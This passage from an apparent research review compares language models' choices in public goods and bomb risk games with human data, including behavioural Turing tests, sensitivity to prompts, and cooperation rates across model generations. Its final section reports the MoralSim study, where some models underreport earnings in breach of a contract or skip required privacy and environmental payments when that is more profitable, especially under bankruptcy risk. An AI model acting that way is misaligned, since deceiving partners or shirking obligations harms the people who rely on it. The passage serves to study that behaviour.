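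Punishment takes money from both the punisher and the target, so in the early rounds it can leave a group slightly poorer than it would be without punishment. Over a longer game the cost tends to fall, because people who expect to be punished for not contributing do contribute, and the others rarely have to punish them.

In the public goods game, the same person might give nothing in a single anonymous decision and nearly everything in a group whose members can punish each other. A low contribution in the basic game shows only how someone behaves when free riding has no consequences.

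### Kindness or confusion

Ledyard points out that people who don't understand the game may choose a contribution near the middle. The decline over later rounds would then reflect learning. In the experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas, people who had played before contributed 37% on average, compared with 47% for newcomers. But two other experiments found no significant effect of experience.

In the version of the game that paid subjects by rank, nobody who understood the rules had a reason to contribute, so Andreoni counted any contributions as confusion. Other subjects saw their ranks but earned money in the usual way, and Andreoni counted whatever they gave beyond what the rank-paid subjects gave as kindness. About three quarters of subjects in the standard game cooperated, and Andreoni concluded that about half of these cooperators were confused about the incentives. *Revisiting Kindness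 and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* reached a similar estimate by having people play with computers, which cannot benefit from generosity.

Both methods could misestimate confusion. Ranking people encourages them to compete, so some who would have given by mistake in the standard game may have held back, which would make the estimate too low. People playing with computers may follow habits they have formed with other people and give money even though they understand the payoffs, which would make the estimate too high.

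Burton-Chellew and Guérin tested whether disappointed conditional cooperators cause the decline in contributions. They had 616 participants at a Swiss university play repeated games, and varied whether people saw their own earnings or their groupmates' decisions. If they do, seeing groupmates' decisions should matter most. But contributions fell more when people saw their own earnings, while information about the others had little or no effect. This suggests that many people start out confused and learn that contributing loses them money.

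Fischbacher and colleagues asked their students ten questions about the payoffs before the game, and every student answered all ten correctly. This doesn't rule out confusion, because someone can calculate a payoff correctly without noticing that giving nothing always earns them the most. Later experiments provide better evidence against confusion by changing the payoffs so that matching the others' contributions made the whole group better off at some levels of giving but not at others. Most people who had matched closely in the standard game continued to match, but only at the levels where it helped the group. Someone who was confused, or was just copying the others, would have no reason to make that distinction.

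Explaining people's behavior as either kindness or confusion may also be too simple. Reviewing earlier data in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey note that the same person can switch between extreme generosity and extreme selfishness, and that people give up money to be mean at least as often as to be nice. Their own experiments suggested that errors are important and that some people enjoy giving itself, but that concern for others' earnings explains little.

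Researchers disagree about how much of human giving comes from confusion, but few would say that none of it does. A model that contributes as much as the average person is therefore not necessarily as kind, because some of the human contributions were probably mistakes.

### How many boxes people open

Crosetto and Filippin tested the bomb risk game on 1,110 people in 38 sessions in 2012. They dropped the 17 who chose 0, 1 or 100 boxes, which left 1,093. In the main version, where a computer collected one box per second, 269 people stopped at 46.5 boxes on average. This corresponds to a risk exponent of about 0.87, or mild risk aversion.

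These people varied widely around the average. The middle half of them collected between 36 and 55 boxes. About 52% stopped before 50, 33% went further, and only 15% stopped at exactly 50, so few can have chosen that number just because it was the midpoint or the textbook answer.

Another 84 people named a number. They chose 43.7 boxes on average, which was not a statistically significant difference from the main version. However, a cluster of them chose so few boxes that Crosetto and Filippin suspected some had misunderstood the task. Removing the highest and lowest 2.5% of choices across the whole experiment excluded more of this group than of the main one, and left the two averages almost identical, at 45.8 and 45.9. The number-naming version is therefore a slightly less reliable benchmark, although it is the one that matches what models do.

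Crosetto and Filippin also changed one feature of the main version at a time. The table gives the averages, converted to a scale of 100 boxes where necessary.

| Version | People | Average boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Main version, 10 cents per box | 269 | 46.5 |
| 20 cents per box | 87 | 40.1 |
| 25 larger boxes, worth 40 cents each | 92 | 49.1 |
| 400 smaller boxes, worth 2.5 cents each | 32 | 46.3 |
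| Two boxes per second | 92 | 48.3 |
| Boxes disappear in random order | 32 | 44.5 |
| Bomb explodes as soon as the player collects it | 122 | 48.0 |

Doubling the stakes had by far the clearest effect. This matters for comparisons with models because the usual prompt offers them a dollar per box, roughly ten times what people in Jena played for. People playing for a real dollar per box might well open fewer boxes than the 46.5 in the main version.

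The way the game appeared on the screen mattered much less. People took slightly more risk with 25 boxes, but the evidence for this was weak, and the abstract of Crosetto and Filippin's published paper lists only higher stakes and previous earnings as influences on people's choices. The number of boxes collected fell from about 47 among people who had just won nothing in another task to about 40 among those who had won around €2.70, then rose again among people who had won more.

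Repeating the game also changed the results. Thirty people who had collected 44.7 boxes on average played five more rounds and averaged 48.8. They knew that one of the five rounds, chosen at random, would count. A single choice may therefore be a better measure than a series, and it is easier to compare with a model's answer in a fresh session.

### Does loss aversion affect the choice?

Crosetto and Filippin claim that the bomb game measures risk aversion without interference from loss aversion. They use prospect theory, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point rather than by their total wealth. A gain of x is worth x^r, and a loss of x is worth −λx^r, where λ measures loss aversion. If λ is 2, losing €5 feels twice as bad as winning €5 feels good.

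No choice in the bomb game guarantees a positive amount, so Crosetto and Filippin take zero as the reference point. No outcome is then a loss, so the choice depends only on r, not on λ.

To test this, the experimenters created a version of the bomb risk game with losses. Subjects found €2.50 on their desks and learned that they would lose it when they entered the game. They then won the money back with the first 25 boxes they collected, and any further boxes counted as gains. The final payoffs were the same as in the main version, so only the description had changed.

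People collected an average of 46.3 boxes in the version of the bomb risk game with losses, compared with 46.5 in the main version. Men and women collected similar numbers in the main version (46.4 and 46.7), but men collected more in the version with losses (48.3 and 44.7). Crosetto and Filippin interpret this as evidence that women are more averse to losses than men but no more averse to risk. They accept that the result is not conclusive, because the gap was not statistically significant in the full sample (p = 0.129) and came close to significance only after they removed extreme choices (p = 0.057).

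The claim also depends on players using zero as their reference point. Someone who came to the laboratory expecting to earn a few euros, or who watched the provisional winnings build up on the screen, could experience earning nothing as a loss. The bomb game gives people less reason to think in terms of losses than a task with a guaranteed payment does, but they may still do so.

### The MobLab students

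Most comparisons between models and people in these games use data from MobLab, a platform teachers use to run economics experiments in class. The dataset that Mei and colleagues used covers 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, in 59 countries from 2015 to 2023. That total covers all of the economic games, so each game has fewer players. More than half of the sessions took place in the United States, followed by Canada and Poland with far fewer.

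In the public goods game, the students gained an average of $9.04 over their $20 endowment. Each contributed dollar pays the group $2, so the average gain equals the average contribution. The students therefore contributed about $9 on average, or 45% of the endowment, which is within Ledyard's range of 40% to 60%. A substantial share of them contributed nothing.

The distribution of choices has several peaks in most of the games, which suggests that the students include distinct types of player. In the bomb game, the most common choice is 50 boxes, but a separate group opens only one. These students may be extremely cautious, may have misunderstood the rules or may not have been taking the exercise seriously, and their choice alone doesn't show which. Crosetto and Filippin would have excluded them. Keeping them lowers the human average and makes people look more risk-averse relative to a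 model. Students who hit the bomb tend to open somewhat fewer boxes in the next round, although the draws are independent.

The dataset is large enough to be a good record of how students play these games in class, including choices that a laboratory experiment with a hundred people might miss. Adding more students would not make it representative of adults in general, or of the doctors, managers and negotiators whose work a model might take over. When Mei and colleagues compare a model's choice with that of a random human, the human is usually a student, and they recommend broadening the comparison group.

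Playing in a classroom could also affect the results. Economics students may have heard about free riding before they play, and Ledyard lists economics training among the weaker influences that reduce contributions. Classmates may also know one another, which Ledyard lists as an influence that increases contributions. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

*Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups* (Van Lange and Bergmann, 2026) reviews evidence that people who care about joint and equal outcomes cooperate more in public goods games, whether the money is real or imaginary. An unpaid game can therefore still distinguish more cooperative people from less cooperative ones. But this doesn't show that people give the same amounts in both cases, which would have to be true to compare their contributions directly with a model's. Van Lange and Bergmann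 also argue that people cooperate more easily in pairs than in larger groups, so the four-player results are a poor benchmark for experiments with only two models.

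## Single decisions by models compared with people's

When a language model plays the public goods game once, it usually contributes about half of its endowment, close to the human average. Models differ much more in the bomb risk game, where their averages range from 14 boxes to almost 58. Most models give much the same answer every time, whereas people's answers vary widely.

### How much the first chatbots contributed

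Mei and colleagues were the first to give both games to chatbots. They compared the March 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with students who had played on the MobLab platform. Both models are now several generations old, but later researchers have reused the study's prompts, human data and methods of comparison.

For the public goods game, the study's payoff table lists average gains over the $20 endowment. The average contributions follow from these. Suppose a player contributes c dollars in a group with three students, who give $9.04 each on average. The player gives up c and gets back half of the pot, so the gain is

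0.5 × (c + 3 × 9.04) − c = 13.56 − 0.5c.

GPT-4 gained $8.39 on average, so its average contribution was 2 × (13.56 − 8.39), or about $10.3. GPT-3.5 gained $7.97, which gives about $11.2. Both chatbots therefore contributed more than the students' $9.0 and earned less as a result.

The standard errors in the payoff table imply that these averages are accurate to within about 20 cents for GPT-4 and 50 cents for GPT-3.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. But the gaps are small, about 6% of the endowment for GPT-4 and 11% for GPT-3.5. The most common contribution was $10 for both models.

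Both chatbots always contributed something, while a substantial share of students gave nothing. This difference alone could explain GPT-4's higher average. For example, if one student in eight gave nothing, the other seven would have to average $10.33 to produce the overall $9.04. GPT-4 would then be about as generous as a typical student who contributes.

Mei and colleagues also ran the game for more rounds. Neither model's behavior resembled conditional cooperation. People's contributions usually fall with repetition, but GPT-4 kept its contribution the same in most sessions, whatever the others gave. GPT-3.5 tended to contribute more after any round that left it with more than $20, even if the others had given less than it had.

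GPT-4 responded much more to the other player's choices in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns the individual more, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round in 91.7% of sessions, compared with 45.1% of students. When the other player defected, GPT-4 switched to defection in the next round in every session it had started by cooperating. So its steady contributions in the public goods game don't show that it generally ignores what other players do.

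### How many boxes the first chatbots opened

In the bomb game, the most common choice for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was to open 50 boxes, which is the risk-neutral number. Their averages alone would suggest that GPT-4 was somewhat risk-seeking, at 57.6 boxes, and GPT-3.5 risk-averse, at 39.8.

A small group of extreme answers explains GPT-4's high average. It opened 99 boxes in 11 of its 80 answers (13.8%). The other 69 answers must have averaged 51.0, with a standard deviation of only about 6. GPT-4 was therefore close to risk-neutral most of the time and occasionally made a choice that almost guarantees earning nothing. A taste for risk would more plausibly have produced many answers of 60 or 70.

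The two chatbots would have earned almost the same amount. If a player's answers have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average payoff is

(100μ − μ² − σ²)/100.

With standard deviations of 17.4 for GPT-4 and 16.3 for GPT-3.5, this comes to about 21 points for each model, out of a maximum of 25. One model lost points by opening too many boxes and the other by opening too few.

Mei and colleagues then had the chatbots play again in the same conversation, with new boxes and a new bomb each time. The earlier results did not affect the odds, but GPT-3.5's choices changed sharply.

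| Earlier rounds | Average boxes opened by GPT-3.5 | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 50 |
| No explosion | 48.8 | 50 |
| One explosion | 26.4 | 25 |
| Two explosions | 14.8 | 10 |
| No explosion, then an explosion | 43.1 | 50 |

After two explosions, GPT-3.5's choices would have earned about 11 points on average, roughly half as much as its first-round choices. Students also became more cautious after an explosion, but less so than GPT-3.5. GPT-4's most common choice stayed at 50, though its answers became more varied.

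Earlier rounds of a conversation become part of the prompt, so GPT-3.5's prompt now included a loss. Its first-round average is therefore a poor predictor of its behavior later in a conversation, even in the same game.

### The behavioural Turing test

Alan Turing proposed testing whether an interrogator could tell a machine from a person in conversation. Mei and colleagues adapted the idea to single choices. In their behavioural Turing test, a computer draws one of the model's answers and one of the students' answers at random, then checks which is more common among the students. The model wins if its answer is more common, loses if it is less common, and ties if they are equally common, usually because the two answers are the same. The computer repeats this 10,000 times for each game.

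Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, calculate the win rate exactly instead of sampling it. Let p_k be the share of people who choose option k, and q_k the share of the model's answers that fall on it. The model's chance of winning is

W = Σ_k Σ_l q_k × p_l × [p_k > p_l],

where the square bracket equals 1 if option k is more common among people than option l, and 0 otherwise.

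The table gives Mei and colleagues' results, averaged over all their games. The last row gives the results when one randomly chosen student plays against another.

| Player | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.0% | 24.7% | 45.3% |
| Random student | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39.5% |

GPT-4 passed by this measure, and GPT-3.5 failed. In the public goods game and the bomb risk game, GPT-4 did about as well as a randomly chosen student, or better.

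GPT-4 beat real people because the test rewards choosing the most common human answer. A player who always chooses it can never lose, as Mei and colleagues acknowledge. This can make the results misleading. Suppose that in the bomb game 50% of people open 50 boxes, 30% open 30 and 20% open 70. Four players would score as follows.

| Player | Wins | Ties | Losses | Distance from the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
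| A random member of the group | 31% | 38% | 31% | 0 boxes |
| Always opens 50 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 10 boxes |
| Always opens 48, the group's average | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.8 boxes |
| Opens 30, 50 or 70 with chances of 40%, 30% and 30% | 23% | 33% | 44% | 4 boxes |

The last column gives the Wasserstein distance, the average number of boxes by which a player's answers would have to shift to match the group's distribution. The player who always opens 50 has the best record in the Turing test but reproduces none of the group's variety. The player in the last row loses more often than it wins, yet its answers are much closer to the group's distribution. Always opening 48 matches the group's average exactly but loses every time, because nobody in the group chose that number.

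Grouping similar answers only partly solves this last problem. Saxena and colleagues sort answers into ten ranges, such as 40 to 49 boxes, so a choice of 48 no longer counts as unique, but it still falls in a different range from 50.

The result also depends on what the interrogator knows. In the standard version, the interrogator knows only how people play. An interrogator who also knew that a model always opened 50 boxes could identify it whenever the person opened a different number. Mei and colleagues mention this alternative but consider it less faithful to Turing's proposal, in which the interrogator has no prior knowledge of the machine.

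Researchers also disagree about what counts as passing. Wang and colleagues pass a model if it wins or ties more than half of the comparisons. GPT-3.5 would meet this standard in the earlier study, where it won or tied 54.7% of comparisons on average, but a random student wins or ties about 61% of the time. Reports that a model "passed" are therefore hard to compare without the underlying percentages.

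### One number for selfishness

Mei and colleagues also estimated the social weight b for each chatbot. Averaged over all the games with another player, a weight of 0.5 fitted both chatbots best, while 0.6 fitted the students best. They concluded that the chatbots act as if they were maximising the combined payoff of both players, and that people are slightly more selfish. The difference is somewhat uncertain, because the two weights fitted the students almost equally well, with an average squared error of 0.05 at 0.5 and 0.04 at 0.6.

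The evidence from the public goods game alone is weaker still, because the estimate of b in that game is mostly the average contribution in another form. GPT-4's 95% confidence interval, 0.449 to 0.533, includes the students' estimate of 0.526. Only GPT-3.5's estimate, 0.468, is significantly below the students'.

The chatbots' behavior in two other games shows a more general problem, which is that the same behavior can produce very different estimated social weights depending on the game's payoffs. In the dictator game, one player divides $100 with another, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the proposed split, which leaves both with nothing. GPT-4 offered exactly $50 every time in both games, but its estimated social weight was 0.5 in the dictator game and 1.0, or purely selfish, in the ultimatum game. Students often reject low offers, so a generous offer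 in the ultimatum game also benefits the player who makes it.

Some models behave differently in the dictator and ultimatum games. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, found that Gemini 1.5 Pro often split the money equally in the dictator game but offered $90 to $99 of the $100 in many sessions of the ultimatum game. A single social weight would describe this model poorly, because it often gave away far more than half when the other player could reject the offer.

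### Five model families and a controlled baseline

Xie and colleagues repeated the games with models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral that were available at the end of July 2024. They used the prompts from the ChatGPT study and collected 50 valid answers from each model in each game. Wang and colleagues later collected 100 answers from each of four models as a baseline for their experiments on prompts. The table combines the bomb game results of both studies with those of the original two chatbots.

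| Model | Answers | Boxes opened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 80 | 39.8 on average |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 80 | 57.6 on average |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 50 | 14.06 on average |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 35.46 on average |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 44% below 50, 46% above 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50 | Mostly 50 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 50 | Mostly 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | Mostly 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 100 | Always 50 |

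OpenAI's main model went from opening almost 58 boxes to opening 14 in little more than a year. A person who consistently opened only 14 would be extremely risk-averse. The change began before GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues found that a January 2024 version of GPT-4 was more risk-averse in the bomb game than earlier versions, while its answers in most other games had become more uniform.

Only about 10% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were exactly 50 boxes, the risk-neutral choice. The rest were split almost evenly between fewer boxes (cautious) and more (risk-seeking), so a mean close to 50 could have misleadingly made the model look risk-neutral.

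Most of the same models contributed $10 in the public goods game. GPT-4o was therefore far more cautious than people in the bomb risk game but near the human average in the public goods game. These results are compatible because the games were designed to measure different things, but they mean that how cooperative a model is doesn't reliably indicate its attitude to risk.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 contributed more conservatively than the 70-billion-parameter version. The smaller Llama 3 and Claude 3 models also gave more varied answers than the larger models in the same family.

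DeepSeek-V3 was the most uniform model in Wang and colleagues' baseline. It contributed $10 in all 100 sessions of the public goods game and opened 50 boxes in all 100 sessions of the bomb risk game. Its contributions were only 96 cents higher than the students', but the difference is statistically significant because the human sample is so large. Qwen2.5-7B contributed significantly less than the students. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B did not differ significantly from the students in the public goods game but opened fewer boxes in the bomb risk game.

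DeepSeek-V3's answers could still reflect a habit of picking the midpoint, and its lower temperature may have made them more uniform.

Wang and colleagues compared how much the models' answers varied by dividing the standard deviation of each model's answers by the width of the allowed range, then averaging the result over five roles in four games. Choosing uniformly at random would give a score of about 0.29.

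| Player | Average spread |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.030 |
| GPT-4o | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.110 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.218 |
| People | 0.231 |

Llama-3.1-8B's answers were almost as spread out as people's, but that variation alone doesn't make the model a good stand-in for a population. It failed the behavioural Turing test in two of the five roles, the most of the four models. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B each failed in one, and GPT-4o passed in all five.

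Xie and colleagues found a similar conflict between the two measures. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest Turing test win rate of the leading models, at 46.4%, but a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had the distribution of answers closest to people's. Its answers were relatively diverse, though their distribution was still far from the human one.

### Developers and generations

Much newer models appear in Affonso's study from April 2026, which tests 25 models from seven developers. Cooperation rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates combine ten games, only three of which are public goods games, so they are not average contributions to a public good. Four of the other games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the ten games last ten rounds.

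The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which a model chose the cooperative action. The prisoner's dilemma has only two options, so the rate is easy to define there. In a public goods game where a player can contribute any number of tokens from 0 to 10, regularly giving half could count as cooperating or not.

First-round choices are closest to the single decisions in the earlier studies, because the models do not yet have information about anyone else's choices. The table compares first-round choices with last-round choices and the overall rate.

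| Model | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56.9% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 32.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 1.5% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 0% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The prompts gave the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated at the start about as often as a generous player would, but almost never in the last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Much of their early cooperation may have been a way to get the other player to cooperate in later rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in more than half of last rounds, which is harder to explain as self-interest. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have reasoned backwards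 from the end of the game.

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size or generation does. The four larger Anthropic models cooperated at very similar rates, between 69.0% and 71.5%, but Anthropic's two smaller Haiku models cooperated only about 39% to 40% of the time. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so knowing that a model came from either company is little help in predicting its behavior.

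Cooperation also changed less regularly between generations than the study's summary suggests. The summary describes falling cooperation at OpenAI and rising cooperation at Google, which is true of some of their smaller models. The rate for OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8% between versions 2.0 and 3. Among larger models, however, OpenAI's rate rose from 23.0% with GPT-5.3 to 48.4% with its successor, GPT-5.4, and Google's fell from 56.2% with Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A new version can evidently behave very differently from the one it replaces, but the direction of the change is hard to predict.

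Some of these comparisons are also unfair because the models faced different opponents. The 16 models in the main part of the study, most of them small, played one another and fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. The nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

When a model responds to what others do, its cooperation rate depends partly on how often its opponents cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of rounds after its opponent had defected. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 68.5% and 5.1%. But Opus's opponents had cooperated in about 72% of the previous rounds, and Haiku's in only 50%. If Opus had met as much defection as Haiku did and kept the same response rates, it would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds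 after the first, compared with about 37% for Haiku. The gap would have been about 12 percentage points, whereas the gap in their overall rates was 32 points.

This adjustment probably goes too far, because a cooperative model also encourages some opponents to cooperate. Still, part of the difference between large and small models probably comes from the study's design. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 2.1% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated, so more cooperative opponents would have made little difference to its low cooperation rate.

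The study does not include the bomb game. Its risk category consists of two versions of chicken and two games about sending messages. In chicken, two players head towards a collision and each decides whether to swerve. Most of the 25 models rarely took the risky option, but a player can swerve to accommodate the other player as well as out of caution. These results can't show how many boxes the models would open in the bomb game.

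### Evidence from late 2026

Saxena and colleagues gave both games to newer models in a study dated November 2026. They tested eight large language models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Gemma, GLM and Qwen families, and collected 50 answers per model in each game. They also tested ten decision models, a new kind of system that assigns a probability to each option on a list instead of writing a reply.

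The language models were better at matching the most common human answer, but the four leading decision models were closer to the full distribution of human answers. In 79 of 80 comparisons between a leading decision model and a language model, the decision model had a significantly smaller Wasserstein distance from the human data. These comparisons average over seven roles in five games, so they don't show whether a particular language model has become more cooperative or opens more boxes, but they suggest that the 2023 chatbots' narrow spread of answers has persisted in much more capable systems.

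In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict how people play MobLab games and answer personality surveys. General-purpose language models predicted people's average behavior better than models trained specifically on behavioral data, but underestimated how much people differ. This tests predictions about people rather than a model's own decisions. A model could correctly predict that many students free ride and still contribute $10 when it plays the game itself.

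The newest averages for individual models in both games appear to be those of Wang and colleagues, whose most recent model dates from March 2025, more than a year and a half ago. The choices of OpenAI's models in the bomb game changed considerably between 2023 and 2024, so the latest models may not make the same choices as the ones tested.

Repeated single answers from one version of a model to the same prompt can predict its next answer well. If DeepSeek-V3 opens 50 boxes in each of 100 independent sessions, the chance of a different answer in the next session is probably below 3%. Few experiments on people can predict an individual's choice so precisely. But the prediction applies only to a new session with the same wording, and it doesn't explain why the model chooses 50.

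Mei and colleagues point out that one chatbot can interact with huge numbers of people, so this uniformity could reduce the variety of decisions in society as a whole. In a public goods game, a group of four students is likely to include someone who gives much more or less than the others. Four copies of DeepSeek-V3 playing under the baseline prompt would each give $10 and end with $30. None would free ride, but the group would earn $40 less than if all four had contributed their full $20.

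## What changes a model's choices: prompts, training and internal features

The results in the previous section come from particular models under particular prompts. Researchers have also kept a game's rules fixed while changing the prompt, training the model further or altering its internal activity. Each of these can shift a model's choices substantially, although some changes that seem important have little effect.

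### Personas and answer formats

Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of altered prompt against their baseline, again collecting 100 answers from each of four models in every condition. In the persona conditions, the system prompt gave the model one of 14 personas, covering gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. In the answer-format condition, the model had to pick from a list of 21 options instead of naming its own number.

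The list restricted the model's choices in the bomb game but not in the public goods game. For the bomb game it ran from 0 to 100 in steps of five, so a model could no longer open 47 boxes, for example. For the public goods game it ran from $0 to $20 in steps of one dollar, so every whole-dollar contribution was still available and only the presentation had changed.

Wang and colleagues summarise the effects with a sensitivity score:

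λ = comparisons with a significant shift / all comparisons.

Each comparison tests whether an altered prompt shifts one model's average choice in one role from its baseline average. A shift counts if its p-value is below 0.05 after correction for the large number of tests. Four models, five roles and 14 personas give 280 comparisons. The table shows the scores and the counts they imply.

| Change to the prompt | Comparisons | Significant shifts | Score |
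|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, all five roles | 280 | 100 | 35.7% |
| Personas, public goods game | 56 | 7 | 12.5% |
| Personas, responder in the ultimatum game | 56 | 29 | 51.8% |
| Occupations only, all roles | 120 | 58 | 48.3% |
| Other personas only, all roles | 160 | 42 | 26.3% |
| Multiple choice, all five roles | 20 | 11 | 55.0% |

Personas affected choices least in the public goods game and most in the ultimatum responder role, the only two roles for which Wang and colleagues give separate scores. The other three roles, including the bomb game, together account for the remaining 64 shifts in 168 comparisons, an average of 38.1%. The bomb game's score could be anywhere from 12.5% to 51.8%, which is still higher than the public goods game's.

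Occupations had more effect than other personas, but this may have little to do with the occupations themselves. The occupation prompts also listed each job's tasks, so they added much more text.

The sensitivity score counts every significant shift as one, however small. Wang and colleagues also calculated it for the consistency of a model's choices in the investment task described earlier and in a similar task about sharing money. When they asked all 25 questions in one message, GPT-4o's consistency rose from 0.994 to 1.000 in the sharing task and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 0.980 to 0.739 in the investment task, and the score counted both changes equally.

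In the games, the score is also more likely to register a change in a model whose answers barely vary. DeepSeek-V3, for example, always opened 50 boxes in the baseline. If it opened 60 in six of 100 sessions under some persona, its average would rise by only 0.6 boxes, but the test would probably count this as a significant shift. A model whose answers had a standard deviation of 22 boxes would need a shift of about seven boxes to reach significance.

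The multiple-choice score is based on only 20 comparisons and is not significantly higher than the persona score (p = 0.084). Still, it is surprising that a list of options could change more than half of the averages. Personas changed what the models chose but had no significant effect on consistency in any of 112 comparisons.

### Seven recommendations

Wang and colleagues offer seven recommendations for experiments of this kind. Researchers should use the model's default temperature with a fixed random seed, and avoid personas unless the research question requires them. They should describe payment as they would to human subjects, and add examples and comprehension questions when a task is complex. They should ask multiple questions one at a time in the same conversation. They should also let the model answer freely instead of choosing from a list, and report how many answers were invalid.

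The evidence for asking questions one at a time is strong only for the small models. Putting all 25 questions in one message lowered Llama-3.1-8B's consistency from 0.968 to 0.756 in the sharing task, but barely affected GPT-4o's or DeepSeek-V3's.

A random seed is a number that determines the random draws a computer makes. If every session uses the same prompt and seed, every session should produce the same answer, and a hundred sessions would be no more informative than one. Researchers who want both a repeatable experiment and a distribution of answers need to use a different seed for each session and record each one.

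The experiments show that free answers and multiple choice give different results, but they don't show that free answers reveal a model's preferences better. The better argument for free answers is that the people in the comparison data also gave their own numbers.

The recommendation to include examples is largely untested in these games. No condition removed the example player who contributes $12 or the one who opens 60 boxes, so the experiment doesn't show how much those numbers influenced the answers. In the consistency tasks, an example made a difference when the model was sharing money but not when it was investing.

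### When keeping money means breaking a rule

Changing the story around a game can have a much larger effect. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) introduced MoralSim, a test that places the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma in business settings where the most profitable choice is unethical.

The model plays John, who runs a business, and the other player is Kate. There are three moral settings for the public goods game:

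- John and Kate have signed a contract to report their monthly earnings truthfully and pool them. John can keep money by reporting less than he earned.
- They run competing AI companies, and each is required to pay a certain amount into a fund that protects users' privacy.
- They make competing household cleaners, and each needs to pay a certain amount to a shared plant that makes an ingredient environmentally safe.

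A neutral version has no moral setting. In the main experiments, Kate is a simple program that contributes either everything or nothing in every round. Backmann and colleagues tested nine models, ran each combination of conditions five times, and didn't give the models an explicit goal. After each round, the model was shown Kate's choice and wrote reflections that it could consult later.

Unlike in a normal public goods game, contributing in the three moral versions does not make the group richer. John and Kate split the contract pool and the privacy fund equally, and the contributions are not multiplied first. In the cleaner setting, the government pays a subsidy equal to the total contributions, and the two companies split it. In each case, a contributor gets back half of what they paid and the other player gets the other half. This marginal return of 0.5 is the lower limit for a two-player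 game, at which a contribution only moves money from one player to the other. A model's contributions in these settings may therefore be explained by keeping a promise, following a requirement or protecting a third party, but not by an attempt to raise the two players' combined earnings.

The table gives the average share of the endowment that the nine models contributed, calculated from Backmann and colleagues' results for the versions without a risk of bankruptcy.

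| Setting | Kate contributes everything | Kate contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 37% | 6% |
| Privacy fund | 68% | 38% |
| Safe ingredient | 72% | 50% |
| Signed contract | 99.8% | 65% |

Qwen-3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 contributed nothing in the neutral versions shown here. When they had signed a contract and Kate kept to it, both contributed everything. When Kate reported no earnings, Qwen-3 contributed 17% and DeepSeek-R1 10%. GPT-4o-mini contributed everything under the contract whatever Kate did.

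The paper's main finding is that no model was consistently moral. Averaged over all moral settings, the share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3 to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. These averages include the prisoner's dilemma, where every model cooperated less, and games against an uncooperative Kate. When the public goods game had a contract, a cooperative partner and no risk of bankruptcy, all nine models contributed at least 98%.

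The contract had the strongest effect, which is odd because breaking it harms only the other player, while underpaying in the other settings harms users or the environment. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship matters, since John and Kate are partners under the contract and competitors otherwise. They cite earlier work by Lorè and Heydari, who also found that how much models cooperate depends on the players' relationship. But under the contract, John has also made a promise and has to lie to keep the money, and the experiment doesn't show which of these features made the difference.

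In some versions, John goes bankrupt if his remaining money falls below 20 in any month. Every model was less moral on average when bankruptcy was possible, although some contributed more in particular settings. When Kate cooperated, the bankruptcy rule cut o3-mini's contribution to the privacy fund from 100% to zero, and DeepSeek-R1's contribution to the safe ingredient from 88% to 6%.

To test whether wording mattered, Backmann and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite two of the prompts three times each, then gave the rewrites to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The share of moral choices changed by only 1.8 percentage points on average, but the prompts they selected left little room for change. One was a contract setting in which both models had already contributed 100% every time. The other was a prisoner's dilemma in which DeepSeek-R1 had cooperated less than 2% of the time. Only GPT-4o in the prisoner's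 dilemma, where it had cooperated 75% of the time, could easily have moved in either direction.

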